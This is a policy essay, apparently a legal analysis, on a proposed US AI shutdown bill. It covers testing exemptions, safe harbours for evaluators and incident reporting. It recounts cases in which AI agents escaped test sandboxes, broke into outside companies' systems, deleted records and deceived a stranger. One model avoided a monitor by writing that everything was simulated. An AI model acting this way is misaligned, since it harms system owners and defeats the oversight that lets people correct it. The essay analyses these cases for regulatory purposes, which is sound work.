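To prove ordinary negligence, a victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm, but need not show intent. Hugging Face could point to the June alert and the quick restart on 7 July. Anthropic's victims could point to an internet connection that neither Anthropic nor Irregular had checked properly. Anthropic acknowledged that careful checks beforehand and monitoring during the runs would have helped expose the problem sooner.

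Proving a loss that the law will compensate is harder. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover purely economic losses caused by a negligent gas leak. A company that spent a week investigating a break-in but lost no data might be unable to recover its costs for the same reason. The company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted would have a stronger claim, because the model damaged something the company owned.

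Self-driving cars offer a precedent for harm during a test. In 2018 an Uber car on a test drive killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They later charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. The test gave nobody immunity, but the only person held criminally liable was the one whose conduct prosecutors could readily identify. If hundreds of AI agents run a test overnight, there may be no such person.

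California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on two broader legal theories in the suit he filed on 16 November. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and allowed its agents to enter other people's systems without permission. It also argues that the danger of unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

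Neither theory depends on what a model intended or on whether OpenAI had released it, so the suit avoids both main weaknesses in H.R. 9917. The misleading-statements claim would not require the state to prove that anyone suffered a large loss. The complaint also alleges incidents involving the RubyGems code library, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, from which models allegedly took non-public data in June.

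Much of the case depends on what OpenAI knew. The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI has called it a "warning shot" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI's own timeline helps the state, because it shows two serious warnings in the two weeks before the attack. The company can answer that it repaired the weaknesses it knew about and that the models then used one nobody had discovered. That is a fair point about the particular flaw, but after 5 July it was foreseeable that these models would look for another one.

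The nuisance claim has some precedent. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. Connecting a paint company to the lead paint in houses is arguably harder than connecting OpenAI to its own agents. But lead paint had harmed many children, and California will have to show that a series of computer break-ins seriously threatens the public.

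The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total would depend heavily on how a court counted violations. If it treated each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face's investigators recovered, they would owe about $88 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

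The injunction could matter more than the money, because a judge who found a public nuisance could order OpenAI to change how it runs its tests, a power that H.R. 9917 does not provide. But California sued almost four months after OpenAI's disclosure, and a trial may be years away. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The incidents at Anthropic and AISI support that description, though others' mistakes would not excuse a failure to act on a known danger. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

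### If these were engineering errors

Some security specialists think the talk of rogue AI is misplaced. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar recalled describing the OpenAI case as "more of a containment story than an attacker story". On this view, the models did what people had asked them to do, and the people had failed to contain them. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reported a more cynical reaction from analysts, who observed that the hacks needed prompting and joked that Anthropic was boasting.

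Anthropic initially took a similar view, describing its incidents in July as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. It still believes that none of them would have happened if Irregular's machines had been cut off from the internet as planned. AISI also found faults in its own test, where some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended limits.

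By September, Anthropic had changed its view of the models. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

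Those percentages probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, since the software running the simulation was set up to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also right when they concluded that the simulation was fake. Even so, the experiments are hard to explain in purely mechanical terms. So is the AISI case, in which a model invented people to deceive a stranger even though nobody had left access open by accident.

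The model's reasoning also made one of the engineering remedies less effective. When Anthropic tested whether a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have caught Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had written that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

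On the engineering view, rules on isolation and live monitoring would have been more useful than an emergency order, along with a duty to investigate before restarting a test and liability for companies that cut corners. The intrusion at Hugging Face ended on 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew its models were responsible, so an order would have come too late to prevent it. An order might have protected OpenAI, whose models were still attacking its own systems on 19 July. The rules would not depend on what the models intended, and governments already regulate laboratories that handle dangerous viruses in roughly this way.

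Bonta takes much the same approach in his suit, dismissing "science fiction fantasies" of rogue systems and blaming OpenAI's management, so the sceptical view, if right, makes the company's legal position worse. That view also exposes a weakness in H.R. 9917, which defines lost control by whether a model had an unintended goal. Engineers may argue about that for months after a break-in. The server's owner can usually tell much sooner that someone got in without permission, and a reporting duty based on that fact would apply whether the cause was a contractor's carelessness or reckless behaviour by a model.

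## Whether tests should be exempt, and what a safe harbour protects

A test of whether a model will deceive its operators works only if the model has a real chance to deceive them. If deception in a test gave the Secretary of Homeland Security grounds for an order, a developer might run fewer of these tests or make them easier to pass. H.R. 9917 avoids this problem by exempting all structured testing. This exemption differs from a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish or sue people who test a system in good faith and under stated conditions.

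### Four kinds of protection

Suppose a university researcher with an ordinary account finds a prompt that makes a company's model hide its actions from a monitor. She tells the company and then publishes an article about it. Four protections might matter here:

- The law could exclude the event, so that the company need not report it and officials cannot issue an order over it.
- The law or the company could give the researcher immunity from a lawsuit or a criminal charge.
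- The law could stop officials from using a report against whoever sent it.
- The company could promise not to close her account.

A safe harbour can provide one protection without the others. A company with no duty to report the event could still sue the researcher for breaking its terms of service. If it promised not to sue, it could still close her account, which might also end her research. Even if the company promised to do neither, a prosecutor could still charge her.

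H.R. 9917, the U.S. House bill, contains only the exclusion, which helps the developer. The bill's duties fall on large companies that sell access to a model, so outside evaluators had no duties for the exclusion to remove. The bill doesn't stop a company from suing an evaluator or closing their account, or a prosecutor from bringing charges. It also doesn't specify who must run a structured test, so the company might cite an outside researcher's own experiment as its reason for not reporting what she found.

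### The argument for exempting tests

The case for an exemption has three premises. Good tests must provoke dangerous behaviour. If provoked behaviour brings orders or penalties, developers will test less or record less. And the public would be harmed more by this loss of knowledge than by officials missing chances to intervene.

The first premise is largely right. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), part of a voluntary European code for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, commits companies that sign it to run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and to give some outside evaluators the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. A serious test may therefore involve a more dangerous system than the one the public uses.

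Testers can provoke dangerous behaviour without exposing the public to it. To find out whether a model would rob a bank, for example, they can test it on a simulated bank. A law could exempt theft from the simulated bank and still cover theft from a real one.

Defenders of a broad exemption can answer that a sealed copy is sometimes a poor test. Attackers have internet access, which is why Britain's AI Security Institute connected its test to the internet. A model may also behave differently if it works out that its surroundings are fake. Some useful tests therefore carry a risk to outsiders, but that doesn't justify exposing them to it without telling the government. Testers could also ask the owners of real systems for permission.

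Open-ended testing raises a problem for exemptions as narrow as the one in California's SB 53, which covers only tests designed to elicit deception. If engineers give a model a week of varied tasks to see what happens and it deceives them, the exemption wouldn't apply because they hadn't designed the test for that purpose. The first premise supports exempting that discovery too, provided the effects stayed inside the test.

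The second premise depends on what a developer would have to fear. H.R. 9917 imposes fines for breaking its rules, such as the duty to report, and for failing to comply with an order, but not for having a covered incident. Without any exemption, an honest developer would mainly face paperwork and the possibility of an order.

Some exemption for testing is clearly necessary, if only because the paperwork could otherwise be absurd. If a company ran 10,000 trials of a model's honesty and the model hid something from its monitor in 2% of them, the company would have to report 200 covered incidents from one experiment, though nothing had left the laboratory.

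It is harder to know whether the possibility of an order would reduce testing, because there is no direct evidence about shutdown powers. The closest evidence on AI is in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which draws on informal discussions with people who test AI systems. Some researchers delayed or narrowed their work because they feared losing their accounts. Others had reason to study milder attacks, or shared their findings only with close contacts.

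Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that their sample left out people whom the risks had deterred altogether. This omission probably made the problem look smaller than it was. But the researchers in the sample feared bans and lawsuits from the companies whose models they were testing, and a developer testing its own model doesn't face those risks from itself.

Research on accident reporting supports the same conclusion but has a similar limit. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, a study of how organisations learn from incidents, describes a consensus that fear of retribution discourages reporting. It adds that every system that switched to confidential reporting received far more reports. This evidence concerns individual workers, who may have little to gain from admitting a mistake. A company with a legal department and a product to sell may respond differently.

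A sceptic would add that developers already have strong reasons to test. They need to know what they are selling, and customers and courts may ask what they checked. Companies that sign the European code also commit to evaluations that are at least state of the art.

These pressures make a large developer unlikely to stop testing, but they do much less to stop it from choosing gentle tests or keeping few records. Anthropic found its January break-in about seven months later because it still had the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 30 days, it would have had nothing to find and probably nothing to report. Developers therefore seem more likely to cut back on record-keeping than on testing, though a law could counter this by requiring them to retain their records.

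The third premise depends on comparing two costs that nobody has measured. Suppose a power to halt tests would prevent one $20 million break-in a year, but would also lead a company to skip a test with a 5% chance of catching a $1 billion fault. Skipping the test would cost $50 million on average, so the exemption would be worth having. If the chance were only 1%, skipping the test would cost $10 million on average, and the exemption would do more harm than good.

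The exemption in H.R. 9917 also weakens the third premise by removing the duty to report. A company that learns something alarming from a test can keep it to itself. The public still benefits if the company fixes its model, and most companies would want to. But neither officials nor a competitor that used the same training method would learn about the problem.

Together, the premises justify protecting developers from punishment for what a contained test reveals. They give much less support to keeping escapes secret, because reporting an escape need not lead to an order or a fine.

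### Drug trials, where the regulator can stop a test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can impose a clinical hold, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) defines as an order to delay a proposed drug trial or suspend one that is under way. H.R. 9917 withholds a similar power over tests from the Secretary.

The FDA can impose a hold before anyone has been hurt. Under the current rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, it can do so if a trial would expose its subjects to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury". The agency can also stop an early trial if the researchers are unqualified or the company has not supplied enough information to judge the risk. It can stop a later trial if the plan is clearly too poor to meet its own objectives.

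Before ordering a halt to a trial, FDA officials try to settle the problem with the sponsor, usually the drug company, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. Officials can give the order by telephone with a brief explanation, but they must send written reasons within 30 days. The sponsor cannot restart the trial until the FDA gives permission. Once the sponsor has answered every point in the order and asked for it to be lifted, officials must reply within 30 days. In a more serious emergency, the FDA can end the whole research programme by written notice and offer a hearing later.

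If a drug's sponsor decides that the drug presents an unreasonable and significant risk to subjects, the sponsor must also stop the dangerous trials itself within five working days and notify the FDA. OpenAI had no such duty when it restarted its hacking tests in July.

Drug law also sensibly separates the results a trial is designed to measure from other harms. Doctors in a trial must normally report any serious adverse event to the sponsor immediately, whether or not they think the drug caused it. But if the trial is measuring deaths, they report deaths on the schedule set in its plan, unless there is evidence that the drug caused one. In an AI test, a developer could similarly record expected deceptions for a later summary and report a break-in at a hospital immediately.

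The rules on contractors would be useful too. A drug company can transfer its duties to an outside research firm, but only in writing, and it keeps any duty that the document leaves out. A similar rule might have led someone to check the internet connection in the exercises that Irregular built for Anthropic.

These powers have not stopped companies from proposing trials. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* counted 739 applications to test plant-based drugs through 2020, of which about a quarter were initially put on hold or withdrawn. Plant-based drugs are a small and unusual category, though, and the count leaves out any companies that decided not to apply. When the FDA wrote the hold procedure into its regulations in 1987, several commenters supported the idea but others objected to the criteria and the process, according to the agency's *New Drug,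 Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*.

The comparison is weakest on incentives. A drug company generally cannot sell a new drug without trial results, so it will keep running trials even if the FDA sometimes stops them. H.R. 9917 does not require AI companies to test anything before a release. If a company could avoid an order by skipping a test, some might skip it. A power to halt AI tests would therefore work better if companies were also required to run them.

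The people at risk also differ. Trial subjects are normally told the dangers and agree to take part, and the FDA's grounds for a hold mainly concern their safety. The owner of a server that an escaped model enters has not agreed to the risk. This lack of consent strengthens the case for oversight, but Congress could not simply copy the FDA's wording, because an AI test usually has no human subjects.

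An AI regulator would also struggle to know which tests to examine. The FDA receives an application before a trial begins, while an AI company can run many thousands of tests without applying to anyone. The FDA does not use clinical holds to supervise every experiment in a chemist's laboratory, and most red-teaming in a sealed sandbox resembles that work. A hacking test with a possible route to the internet is more like a trial in people, but the developer may not know which kind of test it is running, as happened at Anthropic.

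### Aviation, where reports do not bring penalties

The United States protects people in aviation who report their own mistakes. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace can describe the error to NASA, which removes the names and passes on the safety lesson. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up the programme in 1975 and chose NASA to receive the reports because people would be more willing to write to an agency that could not punish them.

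NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the pilot and normally keeps no copy. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the regulator will not ask for the reports and will not use them in an enforcement action. If it learns of the error another way, it can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

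- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot reported it within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA tells people not to report these through the system, so a pilot can use it after nearly hitting another aircraft but not after hitting one. If someone does report an accident or crime, NASA forwards the report to the authorities with the names attached.

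Denmark went further in 2001 with a law that made it illegal for the authorities to disclose reports and barred prosecutions based on them. After two years there was "a clear improvement in reporting", according to a paper published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. That supports the idea that penalties discourage reporting, although more reports do not prove that flying became safer.

The United States already has a version of this protection for companies that report cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would also administer H.R. 9917. Under the statute published by GovInfo, governments cannot regulate or penalise a company using information they obtained solely from its report, unless a regulator has agreed to accept these reports under its own rules. Officials can still act on the same facts if a journalist uncovers them. The statute also keeps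 the reports, and documents written only to prepare them, out of court proceedings.

H.R. 9917 does not include these protections. The Secretary could use a company's report to justify an order or a fine, and voluntarily disclosing a violation is only one factor in setting the penalty. The bill exempts tests from reporting altogether, when it could have made reporting safer for companies. As a result, a company that discovers an escape has more protection if it calls the escape a test than if it reports it honestly.

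A safe harbour for AI companies' reports should protect them from fines more readily than from emergency orders. If a company reports that its model is still running outside its control on other people's servers, officials should be able to use the report to stop it. There is a similar distinction in aviation, where NASA removes the names from urgent safety information and promptly passes it to the FAA.

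Removing the names would achieve little for AI, though, because there are many pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. A report that an unreleased model had escaped during a hacking test would probably identify the company to anyone who followed the industry. Congress would have to limit how officials used the report instead.

The aviation system also protects individuals, whereas H.R. 9917 would take its reports from companies. An engineer who sees a colleague ignore an alert is more like the pilot than the company is. California's SB 53 protects some AI employees as whistleblowers, but it leaves out contractors, consultants and external auditors, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. Those people may be the first to learn that a test has gone wrong.

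The line between a near miss and an accident is the hardest part to apply to AI. A model that tries to leave its sandbox and fails is a near miss. If a model enters a company's server and copies a few files, the damage is small, but the company is still a victim, so calling it a near miss seems too generous. However, treating every unauthorised entry as an accident would deny leniency to the developers with the most to report. A fair compromise would be to require developers to report every entry and reserve heavy penalties for those that hid one or ignored an earlier warning.

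### What outside evaluators can rely on

The exemption in H.R. 9917 does not address the fears that Longpre and colleagues recorded. By 2024, AI companies' terms of service commonly banned jailbreaks and other attempts to bypass safeguards, even by researchers. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work.

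Several companies already had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into another user's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A company embarrassed by a finding could therefore decide that the researcher had acted in bad faith.

The 2024 paper proposed two voluntary commitments. Under the *legal* safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who followed its published rules for reporting flaws. Researchers would have to report problems promptly, avoid damaging systems and stop if they came across other people's data. They would usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, typically 90 days. The company would not have the final say on whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

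Under the technical safe harbour, a company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It could let universities or non-profit groups approve researchers in advance, or offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. The technical and legal safe harbours belong together, because a researcher protected from lawsuits still can't test a model without access to it.

Criminals could pretend to be researchers to get a safe harbour's protection. Courts can deal with this in lawsuits because they can look back at what the person did, and someone who sold a jailbreak to a gang would lose the protection. The problem is harder to solve when the safe harbour also protects accounts from suspension. A company watching someone extract instructions for a virus has to decide immediately whether to stop them, and a researcher and a terrorist may type the same words. Models are also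 far more capable than they were in 2024, so a mistake could do more harm. Approval in advance now seems better for the most dangerous subjects, with appeals for the rest.

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though the paper still described the scope as unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. In 2025, several of the same researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems and shared infrastructure to send each report to every company affected, since the same jailbreak may work on several models.

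Outside testers have some reassurance about criminal charges, because in 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, who try to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to improve security. It does not cover someone who finds a flaw and uses it to extort the owner. Breaking a website's terms of service is not enough by itself for a federal charge.

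The policy leaves two large gaps. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* pointed out that the policy does not affect civil lawsuits, so a company could still sue. The policy also may not apply to all AI research. If a researcher shows that a chatbot gives suicidal teenagers dangerous advice, the fault is serious but hard to call a security flaw.

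In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security testers, tried to fill these gaps with a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt voluntarily (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if somebody else does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

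The leading developers have kept tighter control over outside testing. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI chooses its outside red-teamers and decides what they work on, and that some contribute as little as five to 10 hours a year. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic allows researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists and asks them to notify the company before publishing. These terms are reasonable for protecting customers, but they give the companies a lot of influence over what outsiders examine.

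The European code has the firmest commitment to evaluators, and it took effect as a voluntary tool. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that the Commission considers the code adequate for complying with the AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators, either for their tests or for publishing the results. The evaluators must meet five conditions:

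- They do not deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission.
- They do not intentionally access or use sensitive user data unlawfully, and they limit and delete any such data they come across.
- They do not intentionally use their access for activities that seriously endanger public safety.
- They do not use their findings to threaten anyone.
- They follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

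The promise applies to evaluators the company has chosen under published criteria. A university researcher with an ordinary account would probably not qualify. A company can also withhold this access if it classes its model as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model.

| Source | No lawsuit by the company | No federal hacking charge | No account ban | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
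| Justice Department policy (2022) | No | Yes | No | Covers security flaws, and is a policy rather than a statute |
| Longpre and colleagues' proposal (2024) | Yes | No | Yes, where reasonable | Companies would have to adopt it |
| European code (2025) | Yes | No | Yes | Covers evaluators the company selects |
| HackerOne framework (2026) | Yes | No | Not among the reported promises | Covers authorised research at companies that adopt it |
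| H.R. 9917 (proposed) | No | No | No | Its testing exemption helps the developer |

Congress could use the same law that creates the shutdown power to protect evaluators from lawsuits and bans. This would help officials as well as researchers, because outside tests are one of the few ways officials can learn about a dangerous model from someone other than its maker.

A developer's promise not to sue an evaluator doesn't stop anyone else from suing. If an evaluator's agent escaped and damaged a hospital's records, the hospital could still sue even if the developer had agreed not to. The hospital should keep that right because it never agreed to the test.

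## Narrower ways to write the exemption

Congress could exempt contained tests from H.R. 9917 without exempting a model that gets out of a test and damages a hospital's records. It could narrow the exemption, keep tests subject to reporting, protect evaluators directly, or give officials a separate power over dangerous tests. Six rules cover most of these choices, and lawmakers, California's experts and Anthropic's chief executive have already proposed parts of several.

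### An exemption that ends when the effects escape

The simplest change would exempt a test only while its effects stay inside a controlled environment. This would settle the argument over "outside of" in favour of the narrow reading. A test in which a model lied to its monitor on isolated machines would remain exempt. Once a developer knew that its model had reached a stranger's server, the developer would have to report it, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order.

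Congress would also have to add unauthorised access to other people's computers to the list of covered incidents. Otherwise the new rule would often have no effect, because a model that robs a real bank on mistaken instructions may not have pursued an unintended goal, so the list may not cover the robbery.

A literal rule against outside effects would end the exemption for almost any test with internet access, because even opening a public web page leaves a line in the site's log. Lawmakers could exclude ordinary browsing from the rule and allow effects on systems whose owners had agreed to take part. A bank could then let a developer's model attack its real network, and the test would stay exempt as long as the model went no further than that network.

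A careful developer could also lose the exemption because of a flaw nobody knew about. That would be unfair if it automatically led to a fine, but here it would lead to a report and perhaps an order to contain the model. The server's owner needs both even if the developer was careful.

### Tests that officials hear about but cannot stop

Congress could instead require developers to report covered incidents during tests, but bar officials from issuing orders because of them. Nathaniel Moran, one of H.R. 9917's two sponsors, introduced a reporting bill on 25 June, four weeks before H.R. 9917, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). His bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require developers to report dangerous behaviour and capabilities to the Secretary of Commerce, but it contains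 no emergency shutdown power.

Moran's bill also offers the protection for reports that H.R. 9917 lacks. No government could use a report to regulate the developer or punish it for what happened, and nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer in court. Officials could still use the information to deal with a danger, and could fine a developer that failed to report. A victim could still sue, but would have to prove the case with information obtained some other way. Since the reports would be exempt from public disclosure, a victim who had noticed nothing might never find out about the incident. The bill should therefore require developers to tell victims as well as officials.

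Under a ban on orders, an official could read that an escaped model was still running on a payroll firm's server and have no power to make its developer stop it.

### Deadlines and near misses

California now allows developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and its experts want to cut this to 48 hours, according to CalMatters. The FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, as *Congress moves at tech pace* noted. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both the FRONTIER Act and California's existing law require the developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours.

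OpenAI's experience in July shows how much the deadline can matter. On 5 July, its staff discovered that models had taken administrator control of an internal software service. If the law had treated that as a reportable incident, the deadlines would have fallen as follows:

| Deadline | Report due | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours (California's experts) | 7 July | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
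| 72 hours (FRONTIER Act) | 8 July | The models reached the internet |
| 7 days (AI Incident Reporting Act) | 12 July | The models were inside Hugging Face's systems |
| 15 days (H.R. 9917) | 20 July | The attack had been over for a week |

Only the 48-hour deadline would have given officials a chance to ask questions before the models got out, and they would have needed to read the report the same day. With a deadline this short, early reports will be incomplete, so Moran's bill sensibly lets developers file what they know and add to it later.

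Under all these proposals, the reporting period starts only when the developer knows of an incident or has reason to believe one happened, so a deadline doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed anything. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in. Congress could also require developers to search the records of every hacking test within, say, a week of its end.

Moran's bill would also make developers report near misses, where serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck or someone outside the company prevented it. Claude Mythos 5's attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project might qualify, because the project's maintainer stopped it. If so, Anthropic would have to report it as the model's developer, even though the British government ran the test. The near-miss clause does not apply if a developer's own safeguards stop an escape, though a separate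 clause on evading human oversight might.

The bill would fine a company up to $2 million a day for failing to report a near miss. Fining a company for the near miss itself would be a mistake, because it would give the company a reason to keep quiet. Representative Lori Trahan should keep this distinction in her revision of the FRONTIER Act, which would expand incident reporting, according to a Politico report summarised by Lau and colleagues. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explained that her plan would also let stronger state rules survive. California could therefore keep a 48-hour deadline even if the federal one stayed at 72 hours.

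### Exempting only what the testers meant to provoke

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exempt deception only in a test designed to elicit it. Congress could apply the same rule to every behaviour on H.R. 9917's list.

This rule would work well for surprises, such as a model that disabled its monitor during a chemistry test. But it would work badly when a model does what the testers wanted to the wrong target. In case C, the testers set out to provoke the theft of a bank's records, and a contractor's mistake led the model to steal them from a real bank. A developer could also write a plan to provoke "deception, theft, sabotage, escape and any other unsafe conduct", and claim the exemption for almost anything. The law would have to require a plan that named both the behaviour and the permitted targets before the test began.

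Moran's bill has the strictest version of this rule. Its clause on models that deceive people, resist shutdown or get around safeguards exempts behaviour only if three conditions hold:

- The behaviour arose solely through an evaluation designed to elicit it.
- The model was not in "production deployment".
- The behaviour does not indicate that the model would do something similar in deployment.

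The last condition could remove most of the exemption. Developers try to make tests realistic so that the results indicate how a model behaves in use. A company would have to report what it found in a realistic test, but could argue that the result of a crude one meant nothing. It would be better to exempt behaviour in tests from orders and ask for a summary of the results, since officials probably most want to know about the realistic tests.

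### Containment that an outsider has checked

Congress could limit the exemption to tests whose containment an outside body has checked beforehand. California's experts already want independent evaluators to check developers' plans for containing their models.

The four Anthropic break-ins are the best argument for outside inspection. An inspector who tried to open a web page from the test machines would have found that they were connected to the internet. But "outside" needs a careful definition. Irregular was independent of Anthropic but had built the test environment, so it would have been checking its own work. The inspector should have no connection with the developer or the contractor that set up the test.

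Inspecting every test would be impractical when a company runs thousands of them. An inspector could instead approve a sandbox for a fixed period, and check it again whenever the company changed its network or the model became much more capable. Inspections could also be limited to tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, since a written chemistry exam doesn't need one.

The inspectors would need standards to apply, and California may soon have a body that could write them. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a state senate bill as it stood in July, describes a commission that would publish standards for AI auditors. The commission would also set the criteria for a state agency to designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations", and develop procedures for suspending auditors over conflicts of interest,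 misleading reports or poor records. The bill seems to have become law, since CalMatters reported in November that Governor Newsom had sped up laws creating a register of auditors and standards for their work.

SB 813 would not provide verified containment by itself. Its main criteria concern a system "in operation", which may not include a model in a sandbox. A company also would not be liable merely for missing a standard, but a shutdown law could give it a reason to comply by making the exemption depend on meeting the standard. A company that ignored the standard would not be fined for that, but it would lose the exemption and have to report what happened in its tests.

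Outside checks can also fail. An inspector might approve the sandbox in case B and miss the unknown flaw that let the model out. The developer would then be exempt for the kind of escape the law should cover. Inspectors may be reluctant to fail a client. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The state's experts suggested that officials could assign auditors to companies, which would remove some of that pressure.

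### Protection for evaluators and none for developers

Another rule would give evaluators immunity but give developers no exemption. The developers' side of this rule is the easiest to draft, because Congress would only have to delete the words about testing from H.R. 9917's two definitions. The rule would also end the argument about what counts as a structured test.

Its drawback is that everything on the bill's list would count, including a lie that engineers had spent a month trying to provoke on a sealed machine. An order over such a lie would have to be proportionate, so it would probably be mild or never be issued. But developers would have some reason to run gentler tests, and the department would receive many useless reports.

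The FRONTIER Act gives evaluators immunity, though it addresses a different problem. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, nobody could sue a licensed evaluator over losses that occur when a catastrophic risk from a model it assessed materializes. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by the evaluator's wilful misconduct. A hospital group that lost $1.5 billion of property, with nobody hurt, apparently could not sue an evaluator that had lied on purpose.

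That goes too far, and it misses the people who most need help. It would not protect a university researcher without a licence, or stop a company from closing an evaluator's account. An immunity in a shutdown law should protect good-faith evaluators from the developer and from prosecutors, but leave victims free to sue.

### A power to halt the test itself

Finally, Congress could let officials halt a dangerous test or training run directly, before any incident. The FRONTIER Act comes close, because the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's "development, deployment, or internal use" over an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could cover part of the work and depend on whether particular safeguards were in place. For example, the Secretary could forbid hacking tests on machines that can reach the internet but allow them on machines that can't.

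The threshold is too high for most tests. On 7 July, officials would have struggled to show that restarting OpenAI's hacking tests met it. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, welcomed the FRONTIER Act but asked for officials to be able to make companies fix gaps in their precautions before a catastrophe was imminent. Setting a lower threshold for orders that only require better containment would meet much of that request.

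Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined broader legislation on 30 November. According to Common Dreams, it would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and let the government block models that failed independent tests. Evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access". They could check a sandbox on the morning of a test, unlike an auditor who visits twice a year. But a hacking test often takes place after training and before internal use, so the law should also require a risk assessment for dangerous tests.

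Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI agreed with many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for them, since the draft bill it circulated in October contained nothing like them. Others also support reviewing models before internal use. In September, 20 advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally", in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

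Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project objected to Amodei's approach because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be. They feared that official approval would be "safety-washing". Their objection is strong against a system that certifies models as safe, but weaker against an order to halt a test because its machines are connected to the internet, since an engineer can check the connection without predicting anything about the model.

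Unlike other shutdown orders, an order to halt a test can also leave customers who already use the model exposed to whatever problems the test would have found. Officials should have to consider whether the developer could run the test more safely before they stop it altogether.

### The four cases under each rule

The table shows how each of the six rules would treat the four invented cases: a sealed test of lying (A), an escape from a serious sandbox into a payroll firm (B), the theft from a real bank (C), and a "pilot evaluation" in which 400 engineers use an agent for ordinary work and the agent switches off a monitor (D). The results assume that the law covers unreleased models, that breaking into a stranger's computer is a covered incident, and that the agent in D pursued an unintended goal. In the table, "halt" includes milder orders.

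| Rule | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D | Evaluator protected |
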